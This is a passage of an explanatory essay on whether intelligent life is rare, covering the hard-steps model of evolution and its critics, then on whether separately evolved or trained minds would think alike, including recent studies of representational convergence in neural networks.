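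These expected times don't depend on the rates of the steps. Suppose there are five steps with an average wait of 50 billion years each, and planets stay habitable for 5.5 billion years. About one planet in 7 million will complete all five. If the average wait is 500 billion years, success is 100,000 times rarer, but the steps happen at the same expected times on the planets that complete them. The timing can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

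If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and has 1 billion left, then 5.5/(n + 1) = 1, which gives n = 4.5. The best estimate is therefore four or five hard steps, but it is loose because individual planets vary a lot around the average. The chance that a successful planet has finished all n steps by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, which gives the last column below.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Successful planets with at least 1 billion years left |
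|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2% |

Earth's remaining billion habitable years would be surprising if the evolution of intelligence required twenty hard steps, but not if it required only one. With one hard step, 18 percent of the planets where intelligence evolves would have even less time left than Earth does.

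### What the model assumes

The calculation requires all of the following:

- Intelligence needs every one of the hard steps, in a fixed order.
- Each hard step has a constant chance of happening once the one before it has happened.
- Each would take much longer than the habitable period on average, while the easy steps take almost no time.
- No step is ever undone.
- The last hard step happened recently.
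- The habitable period began early in Earth's history, and we know roughly when it will end.
- We can treat ourselves as a random sample of the observers who evolve.

The model assumes a fixed list of steps, which conflicts with Sagan's view that there are many routes to intelligence, but researchers have extended it to include branching routes. An asteroid could also undo a step by wiping out the organisms that had taken it, in which case the model would underestimate the number of steps. Shulman and Bostrom think this makes little difference at plausible rates of catastrophe.

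The estimated number of hard steps depends on how long Earth stays habitable. Carter first assumed that life could last as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about 10 billion years, and estimated one or two hard steps. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot much sooner. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter therefore shortened the period to about 6 billion years and raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with five or six the most likely. But by some estimates, land plants could survive for as much as 1.9 billion more years. If complex animals last that long too, the best fit falls to two or three steps.

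Andrew Watson of the University of East Anglia found in 2008 that four steps fitted best. According to Centauri Dreams' *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos* (2008), he compared the steps to a series of lotteries in which only the winners of one round get tickets for the next. Anyone who has won every round probably won the first one early, or there would have been no time for the rest. So life's early appearance on Earth need not mean, as Sagan thought, that life starts easily. Suppose Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and life began 400 million years later. Even if the origin of life was one of five hard steps, this would not be very surprising, because life would start at least that early on about a third of the planets where all five steps occurred. Disputed evidence puts the start of life at 4.1 billion years ago, and it would start that early on only about 9 percent of those planets.

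To address the problem of early life, Carter suggested that life began on Mars, which may have been habitable earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites. His other five steps were photosynthesizing bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells by 1.8 billion, sex about 1.2 billion, large animals about 0.6 billion, and humans. They are fairly evenly spaced, as the model predicts. This is only modest support, because there are many milestones to choose from in 4 billion years of history.

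### How rare would intelligence be?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of steps at four (the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) and used the steps' dates to infer their rates. Their method was Bayesian, meaning that they assigned probabilities to the possible answers and then updated them with data. Nobody knows even roughly how long each step takes on average, so they gave equal probability to every power of ten, from about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years.

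They then calculated the probability that a planet like Earth had better than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence. When they counted only two steps, life and intelligence, the fossil dates reduced this probability from 42 percent to 2.6 percent. When they counted all four, it fell from 18 percent to 0.03 percent.

Those numbers depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If a step took a billion years, the dates make an average wait of much less than 100 million years very unlikely, but they don't rule out any long wait. The average waits that are left span 11 powers of ten, more than nine of which lie beyond Earth's habitable lifetime. Most of the remaining probability goes to extreme rarity because the starting assumptions allowed for such long waits.

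Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that, in a three-step version of their model, they would have to rule out average waits longer than about 40 billion years to give even a 10 percent probability to rates at which intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider that limit unrealistically low because a step might require one exact combination of many rare parts. With 100 parts that could each be in one of two states, a random search would have about 10^30 combinations to try. Conway Morris's answer to the similar argument about proteins applies here too, because the exact combination doesn't matter if many others would work.

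Whatever the starting assumptions, discovering a second, unrelated origin of life would show that life is not astronomically improbable. So would evidence that life on Earth began within 5 million years of the planet becoming habitable.

The hard-steps model also yields a prediction about red dwarfs, small stars that burn for about a trillion years. The chance of completing n steps grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time available, so life on a planet with 200 times as much time would be 40,000 times as likely to complete two steps. Since we don't orbit a red dwarf, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. Finding that these planets are suitable would be evidence against the model.

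There is also a philosophical way to avoid their conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Carter's argument uses, people in these rooms should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. They should at first think heads and tails equally likely, but anyone who learns that their room is among the first ten should then think heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that existing at all is evidence that there are many people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads at first, so the two outcomes become equally likely once someone learns that their room is among the first ten.

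The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours a universe in which intelligence evolves easily, because such a universe contains far more observers. Adopting it would reverse the result of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. But by the same reasoning, we could be practically certain that the universe is infinite without making any astronomical observations, which is a good reason to hesitate before adopting the assumption. Philosophers haven't settled whether to accept it, so any estimate based on our own existence depends partly on which assumption its author prefers.

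### Did the environment set the pace?

Carter could think of no reason why the evolution of intelligence would have been delayed on Earth, so he dismissed the possibility that it evolves quickly. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević, 2009) objected that he had assumed unchanging conditions, whereas events on a planet or across the Galaxy could hold evolution back. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright developed a version of this objection based on Earth's geology. They argue that there may have been no hard steps, and that each supposed hard step could not happen until the environment allowed it.

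Oxygen is their main example. The air had almost none for about the first half of Earth's history.

| Proposed hard step | Oxygen needed, compared with today | When Earth had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | None | From the start |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | None | From the start |
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed |
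| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably from about 400 million years ago |

If Earth has been habitable for people for only the past 400 million years, and will remain so for another billion, we arrived less than a third of the way through that period. That isn't late, so Carter's argument gives no reason to think that the evolution of humans from early land animals was hard.

Oxygen explains the other dates less well. The oldest clear evidence of complex cells dates from at most 1.9 billion years ago, some 300 million years after there was enough oxygen for them. There may have been enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Mills and his co-authors suggest other possible constraints, such as temperature, nutrients and the amount of dry land, but it is much less certain that these caused the delays.

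Carter had already answered the argument from oxygen in 2007. Living things produced the oxygen, so if its rise depended on an improbable biological step, the environmental explanation only places the improbable event earlier. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may have been just a matter of time. This reply works only if photosynthesis was not a hard step. They also concede that nobody knows whether Earth gained its oxygen unusually fast or slowly. If most planets take 20 billion years to accumulate oxygen, intelligence would be rare even if it required no improbable mutations.

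Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the last two steps were impossible until the environment was ready. Faster rates became more probable, but more than 60 percent of the probability still went to rates that give intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. This again mostly reflects the very long waits they allowed for. Their better argument is that any rival model must explain why several transitions each took hundreds of millions of years, not only why humans came late.

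Mills and his co-authors also doubt that the steps were as unique as they look. Rival versions may have died out without trace, as Vermeij suggested, or the first success may have blocked later ones. Life, for example, may have prevented a second origin by filling the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which it had begun. Animals are a doubtful example of a unique step, because at least four other groups of organisms evolved complex many-celled bodies. There is little direct evidence for the other possibilities, and Mills and his co-authors say they have not falsified the hard-steps model.

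They propose a test using the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars, which astronomers are starting to study. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on the older planets, neither the origin of life nor photosynthesis can be very improbable. Complex cells, animals and intelligence could still be hard steps.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, respond by proposing only two great obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each requires both a code and something to interpret it, and the code and interpreter are useless without each other. Genes, for example, contain the instructions for building the molecules that read genes. They conjecture that evolution can get past such an obstacle only by a narrow path, because the code, its interpreter and the feedback that keeps them working together must all arise at once. Their two obstacles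 are close to the two hard steps Carter proposed in 1983, the genetic code and the last advance in the human brain.

The mutual dependence of code and interpreter gives us a reason to expect these two steps to be difficult, which a list of milestones doesn't. But we can't infer from it whether such a step would take 100 million years on average or 100 billion. If the first simple codes worked badly but well enough to be useful, selection could have improved code and interpreter together.

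### What other lineages add

Shulman and Bostrom asked whether the evolution of human minds is a good reason to expect engineers to build artificial ones. It would be a poor reason if evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one in a vast number of planets. They therefore looked for evidence undistorted by the selection effect, and found some in convergent evolution.

The selection effect guarantees that whatever intelligence requires evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved again or in a lineage that didn't lead to us. Suppose the chance of any lineage outside our own evolving an octopus's abilities from a wormlike ancestor were one in a million per planet. Observers would then find something like an octopus on only about one in a million of their planets, because their own existence doesn't depend on it. Since we see octopuses, crows and elephants,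 we can reject the idea that complex cognition is astronomically unlikely to evolve from a simple nervous system.

This evidence is only partly free of the bias, because the clever lineages share so much with ours. It leaves several possible strokes of luck untouched:

- Earth itself may be unusually favourable, and every lineage has benefited from that.
- The origin of life, complex cells and nerve cells all came before the common ancestor of octopuses and humans.
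- That ancestor may have had some obscure feature, perhaps a genetic one, that made large brains possible later, much as inherited light-sensitive proteins did for complex eyes.
- The step from complex cognition to humanlike intelligence has no second example.

Octopuses and crows may also have reached complex cognition in a way that can't be developed much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which can beat any human at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three interpretations of the animal evidence. Humanlike intelligence may evolve fairly easily from simple nervous systems, it may be hard to reach from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee, or our distant ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. The lack of a second humanlike species doesn't show which is right, partly because humans may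 have prevented one from evolving.

The timing of the steps can also mislead if evolution sometimes reaches a dead end. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear shuts out all the others, and very few kinds can support humanlike intelligence. Intelligence would then be rare, yet evolution's timing would look ordinary on the planets that had it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the hard-steps model can't detect this.

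Under the model, at most one hard step probably separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps in all and the last has only just happened, the chance that another also happened in the 6 million years since the two lineages split is about half a percent. But one hard step would be enough to make humanlike intelligence very rare.

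## Levels at which separately produced minds could be alike

The dates of the supposed hard steps bear on how rare intelligence is, but not on whether two intelligent species would think alike. That depends partly on what "alike" means. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can both divide 391 by 17 and get 23, though they have little else in common. Whether two minds would be alike therefore needs a separate answer at each level of description, from what a mind can do down to what it is made of.

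### Five levels and a walk home

Many animals must find their way home after foraging, and two of them can differ in how they do it at any of five levels.

| Level | Question | How two systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | What can it do? | One gets home and the other gets lost |
| Computations | What does it work out, and from what? | One adds up its own movements and the other follows a scent trail |
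| Representations | How does it store the information? | One stores a distance and a direction, the other distances west and south |
| Architecture | How do its parts fit together? | One has a single central store and the other has several linked ones |
| Physical parts | What does it consist of? | One has nerve cells and the other has silicon chips |

The desert ants of North Africa wander until they find food, then run almost straight back to the nest. They do this by keeping a running total of how far they have gone and in which direction. If an experimenter picks up an ant at the food and releases it 10 metres further east, it runs the same course it would have run from the food and ends up about 10 metres east of the nest. Some other ants get home by following a scent trail. Both kinds get home on an ordinary trip, so they share an ability, and only an experiment like this one reveals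 that their computations differ.

A wheeled robot could keep the same kind of running total of its movements as a desert ant but store it differently. Suppose both travel 40 metres east and then 30 metres north. The ant might store the way home as 50 metres roughly south-west, and the robot as 40 metres west and 30 metres south. Both describe the same position, but errors affect them differently. If the ant's direction is off by 5 degrees, it misses home by about 4 metres from 50 metres away and by about 44 metres from 500 metres away. If one of the robot's numbers is off by a metre, it misses by a metre from any distance.

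Whether two minds are alike at a given level also depends on how finely we describe that level. Desert ants measure distance by something like counting steps. Researchers showed this by attaching stilts to the legs of ants that had just reached food, which made them overshoot the nest on their return. A wheeled robot would count turns of its wheels instead. The ant and the robot share a computation if we describe it as adding up movements, but not if we describe it as adding up steps.

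The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a similar three-level scheme in *Vision* (1982). His first level, the computational, covers what a system works out and why that solves its problem. The second covers the representations and the steps of the calculation, and the third covers the hardware. Adding up movements belongs to the computational level, while the choice between a direction and a pair of distances belongs to the second. Architecture and physical parts both count roughly as hardware. Marr had no separate level for abilities, since they were what he wanted to explain. Comparisons between species need one, because most experiments on animals measure only whether the animal succeeds.

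### What multiple realizability leaves open

Multiple realizability is the thesis that one mental function can have different physical bases. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for it in the 1960s, using the octopus as one of his examples. If an octopus can feel pain, then pain can't be identical to a particular state of a human brain. Functionalists conclude that the role something plays makes it a pain or a memory, much as a wing can be made of feathers or skin.

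If they are right, a crow, an ape, an octopus and a machine could all plan in the same way despite their different parts, but it doesn't follow that they do. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Robert Barton and Louise Barrett object that researchers on animal minds often assume that similar behaviour means similar thinking. They also doubt that anyone can separate an animal's thinking from the way it senses and moves. In one of their examples, human infants who fail the A-not-B search task can pass it if someone attaches weights to their arms or stands them up, which would be odd if the task simply measured whether they knew where the hidden object was.

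The infant results are good evidence that a test score reflects the body as well as the mind. They are weaker evidence against shared computations, because the body can change the result of a calculation without changing the kind of calculation. For example, an ant on stilts still adds up its movements, though it gets the wrong total.

Crows, apes and octopuses are most clearly alike at the top and bottom of the list of levels.

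| Level | Crows and apes | Octopuses and large-brained vertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Similar on many tests | Some similar feats, but fewer controlled tests |
| Computations | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown |
| Representations | Mostly unknown for planning | Mammals' motor areas contain a map of the body, and octopuses' do not |
| Architecture | Similar sensory circuits in brains with different layouts | Very different, since most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms |
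| Physical parts | Nerve cells, many of them of shared types | Nerve cells |

The similarity in parts is inherited, so it is not evidence about life on other planets or about machines. The most serious gap is in the row for computations, because fairly simple mechanisms can often explain flexible behaviour, as Mikhalevich and colleagues point out.

### Motives and values

Minds can also differ in what they want. Suppose engineers select robots for their ability to return to a home base that always has a lamp above it. A robot that seeks the base and one that seeks the lamp will score the same, and nobody will notice the difference until someone moves the lamp.

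The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He expects more agreement about means than about ends, since energy and materials are useful for most purposes. The cleverest animals give some reason to think he is right about ends. Crows and apes mostly live in groups and most octopuses live alone, so an octopus as clever as a crow would have been under much less selection pressure to evolve an interest in company or reputation.

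### Minsky's argument for similar minds

Anyone who expects separately produced minds to be alike needs a reason that doesn't depend on shared ancestry. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, offered two in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that we will be able to converse with aliens, if they are motivated to cooperate, because they will think as we do. He included that condition because he didn't assume that they would share our values.

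Minsky called his first argument "economics". Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and to manage them it needs ways of representing objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features, for example, has about a quadrillion (2^50) possible combinations of them. An animal that could only remember scenes whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. An animal that divides scenes into objects can recognize the parts that recur. For similar reasons, Minsky expected aliens to break hard problems into easier ones and to use a finished thought as part of the next, as people do when they put one clause inside another.

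His second argument, "sparseness", is that when two simple processes produce similar things, those things will tend to be identical. He and his student Daniel Bobrow looked at what the few thousand simplest Turing machines did. These are idealized computers that follow a short list of rules. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most were soon repeating the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is a simple form of counting. Minsky inferred that any different way of counting must be far more complicated, so a mind that tries simple ideas first will find ours long before it finds another.

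Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. Minsky tried treating 139 and 145 as the same number, which makes 6 equal 0 and 4 plus 5 equal 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but a shepherd couldn't use one to count sheep. In Dennett's terms, ordinary arithmetic is close to a forced move for any creature that needs to keep exact accounts.

Minsky called his arguments "very weak". The economic one gives a good reason to think that minds must divide up the world somehow, but a species that relies on smell might divide it very differently from one that relies on sight. The sparseness argument depends on what counts as simple, because a different kind of idealized computer would put different programs at the start of the list. Evolution also modifies whatever the ancestors already had, rather than working through such a list from the beginning.

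The sparseness argument probably holds for arithmetic despite these objections, but it shows only that minds that look for a way to count will find the same one, and some may never look. The Pirahã people of Brazil have no words for exact numbers, so a human mind can manage without counting beyond small quantities. If the Pirahã took up exact counting, they would still arrive at the same arithmetic as everyone else.

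Minsky also accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, since complicated things can vary in many ways. He thought his arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when a species is still concerned with survival and control of its surroundings. He warned that we can't tell by introspection which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy only because complex machinery in the brain controls it.

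One of his supporting arguments is less convincing. He reasoned that because we were the first species on Earth to become highly intelligent, we probably did it in a likely way. But if there were a thousand equally likely routes to intelligence, as Sagan's argument allows, ours would be no more likely than the others.

### Could alien science be different?

Sagan and others expected aliens to share our mathematics and physics because the same laws hold everywhere. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher calls this the one-world, one-science argument. He rejects it in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), arguing that science comes from an interaction between nature and the investigators, and only nature is the same everywhere. He thinks alien science would differ from ours in its formulation, subject matter and concepts. Intelligent animals in a dark ocean under ice, for instance,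 might have an advanced science of currents and no astronomy. Insect-sized creatures might consider surface tension a basic force of life and hardly notice gravity.

In *Extraterrestrial Science* Rescher adds that intelligent beings need not develop science at all, since whether they do depends on their constitution and culture. Human history supports him, as modern physics is only a few centuries old. He also presumes that we could not gain intellectual access to the science of remote aliens. This is harder to accept in full, because ocean-dwellers who built a radio telescope would have to know how radio waves behave, and we could compare their predictions with ours even if we could not understand their theory.

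In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson argues that if alien physics differs from ours, our theories are less objective and universal than we often believe. Whether that follows depends on the level at which the theories differ. Newton described motion with forces, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange later derived the same motion from a single function related to energy. The two methods make identical predictions about pendulums and planets, so aliens who used only Lagrange's method would give us no reason to doubt Newton's.

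Even on Earth, the form of a theory can depend on history. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to a search that always takes the steepest step downhill and ends in a nearby valley, which may not be the deepest one. One of his examples is an algebra for geometry that William Clifford developed in 1878. Physicists adopted a rival system of vectors, which was less general but easier to teach, and Clifford's algebra stayed obscure for nearly a century. Mabrok argues that training, notation and funding keep scientists in the valley they have reached. He rejects the objection that observations force theories to agree, because observations constrain a theory's predictions but not its form.

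Mabrok's examples are good evidence that history affects how scientists formulate and teach their theories. He also claims that much better sciences almost certainly exist, but nobody can inspect sciences that were never developed. Conway Morris has the same difficulty with the empty regions of biological space. Physicists did eventually return to Clifford's algebra, which suggests that scientists can move beyond some entrenched formulations.

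A small experiment with neural networks bears on both Minsky's argument and Rescher's. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained networks separately on simulated physical systems and examined the equations each one had learned. A network could combine 172 mathematical terms. For a weight bouncing on a spring, which has a textbook equation with a single term, one network learned a theory with 42 significant terms. Most of its important terms were strongly correlated, so the theory was simpler than that number suggests, but it was still not the simplest description of the system. When networks were trained on more systems, their theories tended to converge on Lagrange's formulation or a related one by William Rowan Hamilton, with Lagrange's more common on harder problems. The networks' random starting points still made a large difference to what they learned.

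The networks did converge, but partly because of their design. Fu and colleagues required each network to derive a system's motion from a single function, as Lagrange and Hamilton did. A network designed this way could not have discovered a physics with a different basis, so the experiment can't rule out the kind of difference Rescher has in mind.

Programs trained on human writing are an even poorer test, since they may inherit the habits of human science. Mabrok considers this problem serious but not fatal, partly because the writing also records alternatives that scientists abandoned. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 models from four companies proposed similar hypotheses in an open-ended task, but companies train such models on much of the same text.

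### What each position implies for other optimizers

An optimizer is any process that searches for designs that score well on some measure, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network. Mayr, Gould, Sagan and Conway Morris were writing about evolution, so the right-hand column below is an inference from their views.

| Author | What he concluded about evolution | What it would imply about any capable optimizer |
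|---|---|---|
| Mayr | High intelligence is extremely improbable | Little about what its products would be like |
| Gould | Laws of nature set broad channels, and history decides the details | Its products would share broad constraints with ours and differ in detail |
| Sagan | Many kinds of creature could build a radio telescope | Its products would need only equivalent abilities |
| Conway Morris | Few solutions work, and evolution keeps finding them | Its products would resemble ours at deeper levels too, perhaps including representations |

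Minsky himself applied his argument to all problem-solvers, and remarked that computers also build new structures out of old ones. Rescher wrote about inquiring beings with bodies and cultures, so extending his view to other optimizers is an inference. It is a natural one, because a system with different senses and purposes would probably form different concepts.

According to Powell and colleagues, Gould held that the body plans of real animals are a small fraction of those that could have worked equally well. If the same is true of minds, two optimizers could produce equally capable minds with very different representations. But Gould never specified where the broad channels end and the details begin. His followers could therefore disagree about whether dividing the world into objects is a channel that every mind must follow or a detail of how primates see.

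Sagan's view is compatible with almost any finding about how minds work internally, since it concerns only whether somebody could build a radio telescope. Understanding a message, as he hoped to do, would also require the sender to share some of our mathematics or physics.

Conway Morris extended his argument for convergence to cultures and other planets, but he has not claimed that it applies to machines. He now finds materialist explanations of the human mind inadequate, so he might reject a prediction of humanlike machines based on his evidence.

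Conway Morris also expects there to be few workable kinds of mind, which other researchers doubt. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) map living, artificial and hybrid systems by features such as computational complexity, and find large empty regions. They treat the gaps in their map of systems without brains as possible forms that neither evolution nor engineers have yet produced. The gaps could exist because history and energy limited evolution to a narrow range of designs, and because engineers tend to work with familiar materials. This is a reasonable caution against Conway Morris's view, but it doesn't refute it. The map's axes have no units, so the size of a gap means little.

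Building new kinds of mind would be a more direct test. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects engineers to create "artificial aliens". He thinks some traits of human thinking will be common among these minds, as bilateral symmetry is among animals. He also expects many viable minds to have traits far outside anything that has evolved.

### Rewarding ability directly

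Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps animals leave more offspring, whereas an engineer can reward ability itself. The engineer can also supply the energy that an animal would have to find for a large brain, protect promising designs from competitors and start again after a failure. If high intelligence is rare because selection seldom favours it, as one of Mayr's two explanations holds, these interventions remove the main obstacle. Changing the strength of selection had a similar effect on citrate use in bacteria.

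Rewarding intelligence directly may not remove the obstacle if intelligence is rare because it is hard to acquire. In the Avida experiments, the ability did not evolve when only its finished form was rewarded. If engineers succeed, their success will show that a deliberate search can reach intelligence, but not how often unguided evolution does, because the likelihood depends on the kind of optimizer.

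The design question remains open because a score measures abilities, and many designs can earn the same score. If engineers reward robots only for getting home, a robot that follows a trail does as well as one that adds up its movements. If they carried the robots somewhere new before each return trip, both methods would fail, and robots that recognize landmarks would do best. But those robots could still store their landmarks in many different ways.

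Harder and more varied tests can therefore rule out some computations, and perhaps some representations. Tests broad enough to require general intelligence would probably leave only a few kinds of mind if Minsky and Conway Morris are right, but a great many if Gould and Rescher are. To find out, researchers would need optimizers that start from very different designs and use different materials, because two that start alike may end alike for that reason alone, as the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean probably did.

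## Similarities among trained neural networks, and with brains

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network scores well on some task. Researchers can test the unpredictability version of contingency by repeating the training from new random weights, much as Lenski's laboratory founded 12 populations from one bacterium. They can test causal dependence by changing the network's architecture, data or objective (the score that training improves) while keeping everything else the same. They can also record every failed run, which biologists cannot do for lineages, and examine every part of the finished network.

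Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that the internal representations of neural networks are becoming more alike. They hypothesize that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences would be two kinds of shadow, and a good enough network could infer from either one what cast them. If the hypothesis is right, training leads different networks to similar representations, roughly as Conway Morris thinks evolution leads different lineages to similar bodies.

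### How to compare two networks

A network processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called the layer's representation of the input. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the lists may differ in length and the third number in one need not correspond to the third number in the other. Instead, they compare the relationships between items. For example, they check whether "cat" and "dog", if they get similar lists in one network, also get similar lists in the other.

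Suppose two networks each represent five words with a single number.

| Word | Number in A | Nearest word in A | Number in B | Nearest word in B | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | Dog | 0 | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | 1 | Cat | 3 | Horse | No |
| Horse | 3 | Dog | 4 | Dog | Yes |
| Bus | 10 | Car | 20 | Car | Yes |
| Car | 12 | Bus | 21 | Bus | Yes |

Four of the five nearest neighbours match, so the neighbour overlap is 0.8. Two unrelated networks would score 0.25 on average, since each word has four possible neighbours. In practice, researchers usually compare each item's ten nearest neighbours, and with 1,024 items the chance level is about 0.01.

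Neighbour overlap ignores distances. Network B puts the animals much further from the vehicles than network A does, but this doesn't affect the score. Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, so the difference would affect the CKA score.

Both measures can overstate similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA gives a positive score even to lists of random numbers, and that the score rises as the lists get longer. Larger networks have longer lists, so they can look more alike for that reason alone. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the higher the best score is likely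 to be by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and his co-authors shuffle the items, so that "cat" in one network might be paired with "bus" in the other, to see what scores arise by chance. They then rescale the real score. If 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed 0.5, for example, a real score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

Neighbour overlap has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on the choice of items. With only five words, almost any sensible network will pair the bus with the car, because nothing else is close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how two networks that match on a small collection can fail to match on a larger one. Given a photograph of a car, a vision network may pick out another car in the same pose, while a language network given the caption picks out the same model of car in any pose.

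### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different architectures, objectives and training data. The networks that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weaker networks varied more. The researchers also compared vision networks with language networks, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they measured how much its nearest neighbours in a vision network overlapped with those in a language network. The overlap was greater for language networks that were better at predicting text. The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that indicates strong similarity with some noise or major differences.

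*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) suggests three causes of convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The first cause resembles Conway Morris's claim that few biological forms work, and the third resembles Minsky's sparseness argument. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) uses a theorem to argue that the diversity of tasks is the main cause.

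Huh and colleagues also prove that certain idealized networks would converge completely, but the proof requires every observation to contain all the information about the event behind it. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from one of their reviewers.

The idea seems to work in the small case of colours. Researchers derived one arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in images, and others from language networks trained only on text. Both kinds roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive. Although the language networks had never seen colours, they learned from text written by people who had.

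### How much do vision and language networks share?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Correcting for chance lowered the correlation between a language network's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

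In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can itself remove a trend, because it tends to subtract most from the networks with the most complex layers. In one family of language networks, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they studied, so they consider convergence in the overall layout an open question. But they also found that a routine choice about how to scale the numbers could reverse a trend. In another family, it changed the correlation between size and neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Each family contains only a handful of networks, and trends this fragile are weak evidence for either side.

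It is clearer that networks agree more on which items are neighbours than on how far apart those items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gave each shared neighbour less weight the more its distance differed between the two networks. At a setting where a 10 percent difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39, the networks kept 39 percent of their original similarity score. At a setting ten times stricter, they kept about 6 percent. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but the tendency of larger networks to be more alike also faded, which was not inevitable.

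You and colleagues argue that networks also share structure on a larger scale. For each network, they linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and found that the trees of different networks overlapped. Shi and colleagues point out that such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Those links made up about 88 percent of the shared links, so the trees mostly repeat the evidence from nearest neighbours.

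The strongest evidence against the original hypothesis concerns fine detail. Koepke and colleagues measured the overlap between a vision network and a language network in increasingly large collections.

| Neighbours compared | Overlap with 1,024 pairs | Overlap with 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Part of this fall occurs because the test gets harder as the collection grows. The ten nearest items out of 1,024 are the closest 1 percent, while the ten nearest out of 15 million are almost identical to the original. When Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1 percent at every collection size, the overlap stayed stable. But difficulty can't explain all of the fall, because two vision networks or two language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast in smaller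 collections. As they increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while copies of one language network trained from different random weights overlapped almost as much as before.

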